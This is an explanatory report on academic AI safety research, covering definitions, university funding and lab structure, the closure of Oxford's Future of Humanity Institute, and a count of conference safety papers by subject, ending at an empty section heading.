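# Universities and AI Safety Research: Incentives, Funding and Independence

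## What counts as academic AI safety research, and how a university lab works

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems through misbehaviour, misuse or loss of human oversight. It is done in universities, the companies that build the most capable systems, non-profit organisations and government institutes. A professor who takes up the subject works under the same rules as colleagues in the rest of computer science. She competes for grants, supervises doctoral students, publishes peer-reviewed papers and, in many countries, has to pass a review before her post becomes permanent. These rules predate the field and affect which safety questions academics take up and how well they answer them.

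### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "AI safety". In the narrow sense, the field covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud or try to build a weapon. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

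The broad sense adds work on more ordinary failures. This work covers robustness (whether a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile), uncertainty (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and explanation (whether people can find out why it gave a particular answer). *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the dangers they address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers in data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes the classic puzzle of how to build an agent that lets people correct it. The review's breadth comes partly from its search, which selected AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on classifiers and mislabelled data could qualify if it gave safety as a motive.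 The search ended in November 2023, so it missed later work.

Bengio and colleagues use a scope between these two. They consider only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and group its risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including ordinary unreliability) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. The 2025 edition of their report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but they dropped these in the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

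In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project should count as AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and compare it with two others. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft or power plants and estimates how likely each one is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the engineering view excludes theoretical arguments about advanced AI and proposals for governing it, such as licences for very large training runs, and that the catastrophic view marginalises research on bias, misinformation and privacy. They want a definition that explains what existing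 safety research has in common and also helps to reduce harm. Their definition still excludes most work on who may legitimately hold power through AI, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, because preventing harm is not the main aim of that work.

There are reasons to define AI safety more narrowly. Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of conference papers, does so by putting reliability and explanation in a separate category, so that general improvements in how well models work don't count as progress in safety. The narrow definition also matches the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These frameworks state which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger which precautions. Silva and Oduro nevertheless criticize the definition they use. They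 argue that it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias, and that it obscures harm to Black people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh raise a related concern. If people identify AI safety with human extinction, researchers who approach it from other angles may feel shut out, and people who doubt the extinction forecasts may resist safety measures altogether.

Most of the practical difficulty in classifying research comes from borderline cases, for which Silva and Oduro publish their rules. They count research on how models represent and process information (interpretability) as safety, even when the model is a toy, but they count explanations meant for the people a decision affects as ethics. They classify methods for training models without exposing personal data as ethics, and attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety. In their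 scheme, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs is a reliability topic when the model only classifies images, and a safety topic when it is a language model. Another team could reasonably classify any of these differently, which is one reason counts of the field differ so much.

AI ethics research is the field closest to AI safety research. It studies harms AI systems do to people and groups, especially discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable, usually in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two fields to different sources. Safety research grew out of philosophical arguments about superintelligent machines, which a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped turn into a technical agenda. Ethics research draws on applied ethics, critical theory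 and the social study of technology. When a system causes harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for historical inequities that the system has absorbed and amplified.

AI safety and AI ethics still overlap in subject. Both fields study opaque models, one under the name interpretability and the other under transparency, and both ask how people can supervise systems they do not fully understand. Roytburg and Miller describe two standing complaints that keep the fields apart. Some on the ethics side say that a preoccupation with unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Some on the safety side say that calls for justice or inclusivity rarely specify what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller do not take a side. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's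 definition, much ethics research is safety research, so the dispute is partly about the name, though the name can affect who gets grants and whom governments consult.

### Four kinds of organisation

Safety research in universities is usually done by an academic safety group, meaning a professor's lab, centre or institute that does safety research as a main activity. One example is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Outside universities, frontier AI companies have safety teams that work on the companies' own models. Among non-profits, Apollo Research and Redwood Research do technical safety research, and METR tests the most capable models. Transformer's critical article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most such non-profits depend on donors worried about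 the effects of very powerful AI. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much safety research. Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Bengio and colleagues, the UK institute also awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each for projects on protecting social systems from AI-related harm.

Each setting rewards something different. In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) compare the four from their own experience of working across them. Their field is online trust and safety, which deals with the abuse of internet services, so the comparison applies only roughly to AI. Academics, they write, advance by making original contributions to a discipline, which universities measure by publications, citations and grants. Company researchers advance when their work serves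 the business, and their employers may track its effect on products or revenue. Government researchers have to produce evidence that officials can use and that stands up to public scrutiny. Researchers at non-profits try to inform the public and influence policy, and media coverage and outside grants count as success. That last description fits a campaigning organisation better than METR or Redwood, whose output is largely technical.

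People also often work across these boundaries. Researchers at Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Apollo Research helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute served in its secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed it.

### One university project, from proposal to review

Suppose an assistant professor of computer science wants to know whether a language model's safety training survives when a stranger retrains the model on harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes tests for this sort of tampering among the field's unsolved problems. The professor does not yet have tenure, which is a permanent academic post. In the United States, the probationary period before tenure usually ends in a review around the sixth year.

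She needs money, mostly for students' pay and computing, so she writes a proposal to a government agency, a philanthropic foundation or a company. She chooses the question knowing what funders have asked for, which gives them a say in what academics work on. At an agency such as the US National Science Foundation, other academics read and score the proposals, and agency staff then decide which to fund. Menking and colleagues put the success rate there at generally below 30 per cent. If the proposal succeeds, she becomes the principal investigator, the researcher who holds the grant and answers for the work done on it. The grant funds the project and adds an entry to her record that will matter later. The university receives the money on her behalf and, under most government grants, keeps a share for buildings and administration, known as indirect costs. Some universities also give new professors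 start-up funds, which let them begin without a grant.

Next she recruits a doctoral student. In American departments, a committee of professors usually admits students, considering which colleagues can fund them; in much of Europe, the professor advertises a paid position and picks from the applicants. Strong applicants often have several offers, and a supervisor's topic and reputation weigh heavily in their choice. The student who joins this project gets a stipend, training and a thesis subject, and does most of the daily work because the professor also has to teach, serve on committees and write the next proposal.

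During the experiments, the student decides the details and the professor decides what is worth the budget. The lab also faces two outside constraints, compute and access to a suitable model. Compute is the computing power needed to train, run or study AI models, which the lab must rent, borrow from a shared university cluster or ask a sponsor to donate. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The student can inspect the model, retrain it and publish exactly what he did. A malicious user can retrain it too, which is why the professor's question matters.

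Most leading companies keep their models' weights to themselves, so outsiders usually have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's inner workings, including the weights and the calculations that lead to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access lets outside examiners mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it. The student's project all but requires this access. Some companies sell a retraining service for their closed models, but the customer never receives the weights and the company can refuse the data. The student therefore works with open-weight models and can only infer that his findings apply to closed ones.

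To measure the result, he needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Here it might be several hundred dangerous requests, scored by the share the model refuses before and after retraining. Other labs that use the same benchmark can compare their results with his. But Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, and scores can be too high if the model's training data included the test questions.

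After some months, the student and professor write up the work as a conference paper, a short article that reviewers judge alongside everything else submitted by the same deadline. In machine learning, these papers do the job that journal articles do in most other sciences. The reviewers are volunteers, many of them doctoral students or company researchers, and normally do not see the authors' names. A more senior reviewer considers their reports and the authors' reply and makes a recommendation, and the organisers make the final decision. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

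Most authors post a preprint, a version of the paper that goes on a public server before peer review is complete or without any. They alone decide whether to post one, and doing so brings them early readers and lets them publicly claim to have found the result first. Readers get the result sooner but have to judge its quality themselves. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a machine-learning conference meets, people have usually seen the big papers on social media. Conference acceptance still matters because universities can count accepted papers.

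The student, who did most of the work, is normally listed as first author and the professor as last, an order that readers in the field know how to interpret. The paper becomes a chapter of the student's thesis. A committee of professors, usually including his supervisor, decides whether the thesis earns a doctorate. Many departments expect several papers but set no fixed number. Colleagues and outside experts will consider the paper, along with the professor's other publications, citations and grants, when they advise the university on her tenure. She will also cite it in her next grant proposal as evidence that she can finish what she starts.

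## How university safety groups grew from 2016 to 2026

### The first grants and the Berkeley centre

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Researchers from universities, non-profits and companies signed it, and Elon Musk promised $10 million for the work. By July the institute had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,186,000 towards the programme.

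The awards averaged about $190,000 a team, enough for perhaps a doctoral student or two but not for a new lab. They also covered much more than the control of very powerful systems. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford worked on AI that learns what people want by observing them. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich wanted them to notice when they were failing to cope with a new situation. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, and Veloso was a past president. The programme therefore had respected researchers behind it, but their own projects were close to ordinary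 AI research. The project that Kumar describes as dealing with superintelligent systems went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit outside any university.

The next large sum went to a single centre at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy to support its launch. Few people interested in AI risk had Russell's standing in the field, partly because he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of its most widely used textbooks. Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that it knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Seven other professors joined him, three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at Michigan. Their proposed topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system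 infers people's goals from their behaviour, and objectives that contain terms such as "health", which nobody can define completely.

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to build a field as well as pay for research. They expected a centre to give curious researchers somewhere to learn about safety, let committed ones spend more time on it, and establish the work as part of machine learning. They had also been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and it seemed to them that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centres.

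The centre depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. He had already committed most of his other research money, or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because it considered those awards very competitive. Its staff estimated a 50 per cent chance that, two years on, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with their technical advisers.

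Caution about the reputation of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, was realistic. David Krueger, an AI professor at the Université de Montréal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

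Part of the reason was that alignment had developed outside universities. Many of its ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and alignment researchers often published on LessWrong, an online forum that also carries posts on transhumanism and on the forum itself. Krueger wrote there that some of the forum's unsupported claims led established academics to conclude that its members were very confident and knew very little. Safety researchers outside universities often saw no reason to seek academics' attention. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy and did not want to.

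### What changed around 2023

Academic opinion began to shift after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal signed it. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, so it was hard for sceptical colleagues to dismiss them as outsiders recruiting for a cause.

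Governments took an interest in the same year. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and China was among the countries that signed its declaration. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). Officials now wanted summaries of research that many university departments had ignored, and helping to write them was now a respectable use of a professor's time.

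Student interest grew too. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that its applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. MATS is not a university programme, so these figures reflect interest in the field but are little guide to how many places professors can offer. Saphra, who was about to become a professor at Boston University, said that academia was not short of students who wanted to work on safety. Students also formed their own groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment, which introduce newcomers to the subject through reading groups.

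Evidence of change inside particular universities is more anecdotal. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, describes one faculty member who wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Four others at the same university were starting to learn about existential risk from AI. The student called this weak evidence but expected academia's share of safety research to grow faster than that of companies or non-profits.

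A commenter on the post agreed that more money would come but doubted that it would go to the problems forum members cared about. The commenter argued that to publish in a serious AI venue, a researcher generally has to show that a method works or use theory to explain something already observed. Academics would therefore choose problems with existing systems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, reducing its prejudices, or extending to AI components the hazard analysis that aircraft undergo before they fly. The commenter could not see how a student would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans.

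In Montréal, the change is easiest to see in individual careers. Krueger is now a professor there and works on the subject his colleagues once called fringe. Bengio, long known for making AI more capable, has become one of the most prominent scientists warning about it. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, was scientific adviser to the chair of the 2026 report. The report's writing group also included Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student in computation, cognition and language at the University of Cambridge, who co-wrote the section on what current AI systems can do. He was the university's only researcher in the group (University of Cambridge, 2026).

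Chinese researchers took up the subject over the same period. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, found that Chinese technical work on frontier safety had become substantially more relevant and better in quality, and that 11 research groups wrote a large share of the papers. Their topics included unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) and tests for whether a model seeks power. Peking University and Tsinghua University were among the founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. At an event reported in *AI Safety in China #19*, the Tsinghua professor and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao pointed to the growing number of technical safety teams in the country.

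### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which had done the most to make AI safety known, while other universities were adding safety researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with a small part of the entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million. Ough (2024) recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that this was enough to employ a few people for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers did not have to teach, and Bostrom gradually put less pressure on them to publish in conventional academic ways.

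The institute produced much AI safety research under this arrangement. Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide readership. Staff surveyed AI experts about when machines would outperform people, a practice that later became common. Jan Leike, after a period at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is now routinely used by chatbot developers. With philanthropic money, the institute grew larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

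In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university said publicly that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

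In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 a university representative told him that Oxford did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email cannot explain it. It's harder to rule out that the email influenced the faculty's decision about contracts, which came within months of the investigation's end.

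In its closure statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and former staff gave Ough examples. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, was offered philanthropic money to extend a Covid forecasting project to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Later the institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was badly received. Ough heard the faculty's side only second-hand, because its chair declined to comment and the university answered his detailed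 questions with its existing statement.

People from the Future of Humanity Institute also blamed its own conduct. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences were minor, such as travelling without a risk assessment or forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty had to pay for. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Anders Sandberg, who was there almost from the beginning, wrote in the *FHI Final Report* that the institute had invested too little in university politics, had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and had failed to organise itself properly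 as it grew.

These accounts differ less than they first appear to. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. A philosophy faculty that hires and promotes people for their papers had little reason to defend a much larger group that cared little about such papers, especially if it also had to process the group's grants and expenses.

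The faculty could act on that judgement because it controlled who the institute hired. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, a severe limit for a group that needs computer scientists. Because dismissing people at Oxford was practically impossible, the institute relied on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. The short contracts allowed Bostrom to gamble on unusual candidates, but they also allowed the faculty to end the institute without dismissing anyone, by letting the contracts run out.

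Producing work that the host faculty recognised did not secure the Global Priorities Institute a permanent place at Oxford. The institute, founded in 2018, studied how to do the most good, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed philosophy and economics journals. In November 2024 Ough cited it as a comparable body that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and he called it "more academically legible". It closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason on its website.

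### Bodies outside the university

A professor can avoid many of these problems by setting up a separate organisation. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, hold conferences and work with companies and non-profits without going through the university each time. A non-profit can do all of this. It can also hire engineers who have never written an academic paper and set its own salaries, whereas the institute had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay structure. Sandberg wrote that pressure to appoint people with conventional academic backgrounds had also kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

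Before the field had much money, professors were already setting up separate organisations while keeping their university posts. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, did this in 2014 when he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He could then campaign on AI under a separate name, and MIT did not have to house or administer the campaign. The institute's 2015 programme also sent money to universities, including about $340,000 for Stuart Russell's research at Berkeley.

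The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later became a separate organisation. Oxford lost the group, along with the staff and grants it went on to attract. When the institute got into difficulty, its senior staff considered leaving Oxford too. They also discussed hiring a chief executive, joining one of the university's colleges and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans went ahead, partly because staff did not want to give up the Oxford name.

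Some of that value is public trust. Transformer argues that slow procedures such as peer review and years of training help scientists earn the public's confidence, and that safety researchers who built their own institutions gave up some of that inherited legitimacy. Another part is training students. The Future of Humanity Institute offered doctoral scholarships and a summer programme for undergraduates, and the Global Priorities Institute prepared young economists for doctoral study at universities such as Stanford and Chicago. Independent organisations such as MATS can train people, but only universities can award doctorates.

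Some groups have tried to combine a university base with funding that does not all pass through the university. Before the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford closed, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants towards its operating costs, worth £2,395,000 in total, through both the university and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. The institute's Oxford post-holders still depended on the university.

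Tsinghua and Peking universities helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and state-backed laboratories. The association acts as China's counterpart to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute in international discussions. Membership gives the universities a voice in those discussions without requiring them to move their research groups out. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the association's founding as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but warn that it faces substantial obstacles at home and growing geopolitical tension abroad.

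### Agents, new money and the safety label in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, gave university researchers an urgent new subject. The clearest example comes from China, where the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, prompted warnings from cybersecurity authorities. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, researchers at Tsinghua worked with the company Ant Group on a framework for securing such an agent throughout its life cycle. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University worked with a government think tank to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw. Both projects are standard security research, which computer science departments already know how to do and reward, and this probably helps explain why academics could respond so quickly.

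In the United States, university research on the safety of AI agents has also attracted company money, though the gift described here pays for only one student. In October 2026 the UVA School of Data Science announced in *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* that Mace AI, a security company in Miami, would fund a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. Stephen Turner, the school's assistant dean for research, said that companies and universities were giving agents privileged permissions faster than anyone could explain how the agents made decisions. Mace AI sells tests that look for weaknesses in other companies' agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Turner and the company both pointed to how much access agents already have, and neither cited a particular accident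 as the reason for the gift.

Much larger public grants often go to centres that define their subject more broadly. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, a consortium of four universities led by the University of Maryland, has $20 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation. In August 2026, it gave just over $515,000 to five new projects (Ventsias, 2026). One aims to help autonomous drones make safer predictions in cities. The others examine how people regain trust after an AI system fails, how they express trust in everyday language, how to teach public health workers about AI, and how local governments put AI principles into practice.

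None of these five projects is mainly about misalignment, misuse or loss of control, so none would count as AI safety research under the narrow definition. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the drone project would qualify because it aims to prevent harm, and the study of trust after failures might. The grants roughly match the 2023 commenter's prediction that money would go to existing systems and responsible use, but one round of small grants is weak evidence of a national trend. The consortium does not claim to be an alignment group, but counting every centre for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI as part of the growth of safety research causes confusion.

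A similar problem affects institutes with more specific names. At Tsinghua, for example, technical researchers study agent security, while the Institute for AI International Governance concentrates on policy. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper about which Chinese bodies could work with foreign AI safety institutes, recommends the Tsinghua institute for international cooperation but not for technical research and evaluation. Agarwal's lab in Virginia is a borderline case because its new fellowship covers interpretability, which counts as safety under Silva and Oduro's rules, but also explainability and trustworthiness, which may not.

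Some groups not labelled as AI safety groups did regular safety research. The Global Priorities Institute described itself as a centre for philosophy, economics and psychology, but its publication list has a section on risks from AI with about a dozen philosophy papers, most from 2023 or later. Four of these, by Elliott Thornley and co-authors, are about designing an agent that lets people shut it down. This is a version of a problem that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found to be among the least studied in their review of the field.

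## What the publication record shows

Published papers are a better guide to the growth of AI safety research than the names of institutes, because a title and abstract describe what the researchers studied. Several teams have now sorted through thousands of papers to decide which are about safety, mostly with the help of language models. Those that looked at trends found rapid growth, but they disagree about the size of the field, and few recorded whether the authors worked at universities or companies.

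### Safety papers at ten conferences

The most recent count is a November 2026 study by Silva and Oduro, which covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four general machine-learning and AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) supplied 76.5 per cent of the papers, and three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) supplied 21.1 per cent. The remaining 2.5 per cent came from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, smaller conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. The study covers only each conference's main programme, so it leaves out workshops and the separate tracks that some conferences run for datasets and benchmarks, although benchmarks are a common product of safety research.

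Silva and Oduro sorted the papers with two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, an inexpensive model, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a later check could remove a misplaced paper but could not recover a dropped one. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. The second model read the candidates with longer instructions and scored how central safety was to each. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers in which safety was only a minor topic and kept 2,182.

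They checked these labels by repeating both stages on samples with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85 per cent of the time on whether safety was central enough. The second figure is inflated because most candidates pass, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for the first decision and only 0.46 for the second.

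One of the two authors then judged the papers on which the models disagreed. On the first decision, the author sided with the study's model in only 12 of 30 cases, and in the other 18 would have dropped a paper that the model had kept. The first stage therefore lets in too many papers, as Silva and Oduro intended. On the second decision, the author sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. This check could not catch papers that both models misjudged. But the number of candidates and the number of papers that passed the second stage rose in parallel from year to year, so the trend does not depend on how strict the second stage was.

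The ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 0.5 per cent of their total, and 126 over the next two years. The count then rose to 160 in 2023 (1.5 per cent), 580 in 2024 (4.0 per cent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), so more than half of all the safety papers appeared in the final year. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, from 6,946 papers to 20,160, so the share is a fairer measure of growth than the count, and it rose about thirteenfold. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

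The steep rise after 2023 fits the shift in academic opinion that followed ChatGPT's release, allowing some months for research and review. Part of it may also come from how Silva and Oduro classify papers. They count work on resisting misleading inputs as safety research for language models but not for image classifiers, so some researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models would have begun to count as safety researchers while doing similar work. Silva and Oduro do not estimate how many did.

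### Subjects and kinds of evidence

Silva and Oduro also gave each safety paper one main subject. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the total.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend) | 398 | 18.2% |
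| Resistance to hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Evaluation of harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how goal-directed systems behave) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception by models | 14 | 0.6% |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it worked against its overseers) | 2 | 0.1% |
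| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| All other subjects | 81 | 3.7% |

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluation and biological risk together make up 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 per cent. Silva and Oduro point out that the field bases its public case on these catastrophic risks. The number is small partly because it includes only papers mainly about these four subjects. A paper on tricking a model into explaining how to culture a pathogen could count as red-teaming, and one on looking inside a model for signs of deception could count as interpretability. Even so, the proceedings of these conferences include very little on how to contain a model that is working against its developers.

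Companies had published little on control either, at least until 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability. None was mainly about control, and only one was about deliberately building a misbehaving model to study it. The companies did publish proportionally more on dangerous capabilities, with nine of the 80 papers on safety evaluations. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different categories and periods, but it suggests that companies have neglected control too.

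The mix of subjects has also changed. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, mainly through interpretability. By 2025 that proportion had fallen to about a third, and around 60 per cent of papers were about attacking models, defending them, constraining them or testing them for threats. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, went from about six papers to about eight, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because a much larger group of people arrived to work on chatbots. Silva and Oduro describe this fall in share as the area almost disappearing.

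Silva and Oduro found that 93.8 per cent of the papers use automated metrics, which are scores a program can compute, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A paper could use several kinds of evidence, and 37.6 per cent also analyse a model's internal workings. Only 1.1 per cent include a study of people, 0.8 per cent draw on systems in actual use and 0.4 per cent, about nine papers, report an audit. Ethics papers use automated metrics less often (68.5 per cent), but include studies of people (10.5 per cent) and audits (4.9 per cent) far more often.

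Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because researchers can study how a network stores a fact without interviewing anyone. But they can't easily learn from test scores whether a tired employee will notice an AI agent's mistake, or whether a safeguard still works after months of use. Conferences' preference for benchmark results probably discourages studies of these questions, and outsiders can seldom see the records of systems in use.

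Silva and Oduro did the count mainly to find out whose harm safety researchers consider. They report that 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, against 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their classification rules, which put most research on social bias under ethics. They therefore also looked at vocabulary, regardless of how the abstracts were classified, and found that only three of 254 abstracts focused on race described the harm in the language of safety.

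### How the definition drives the count

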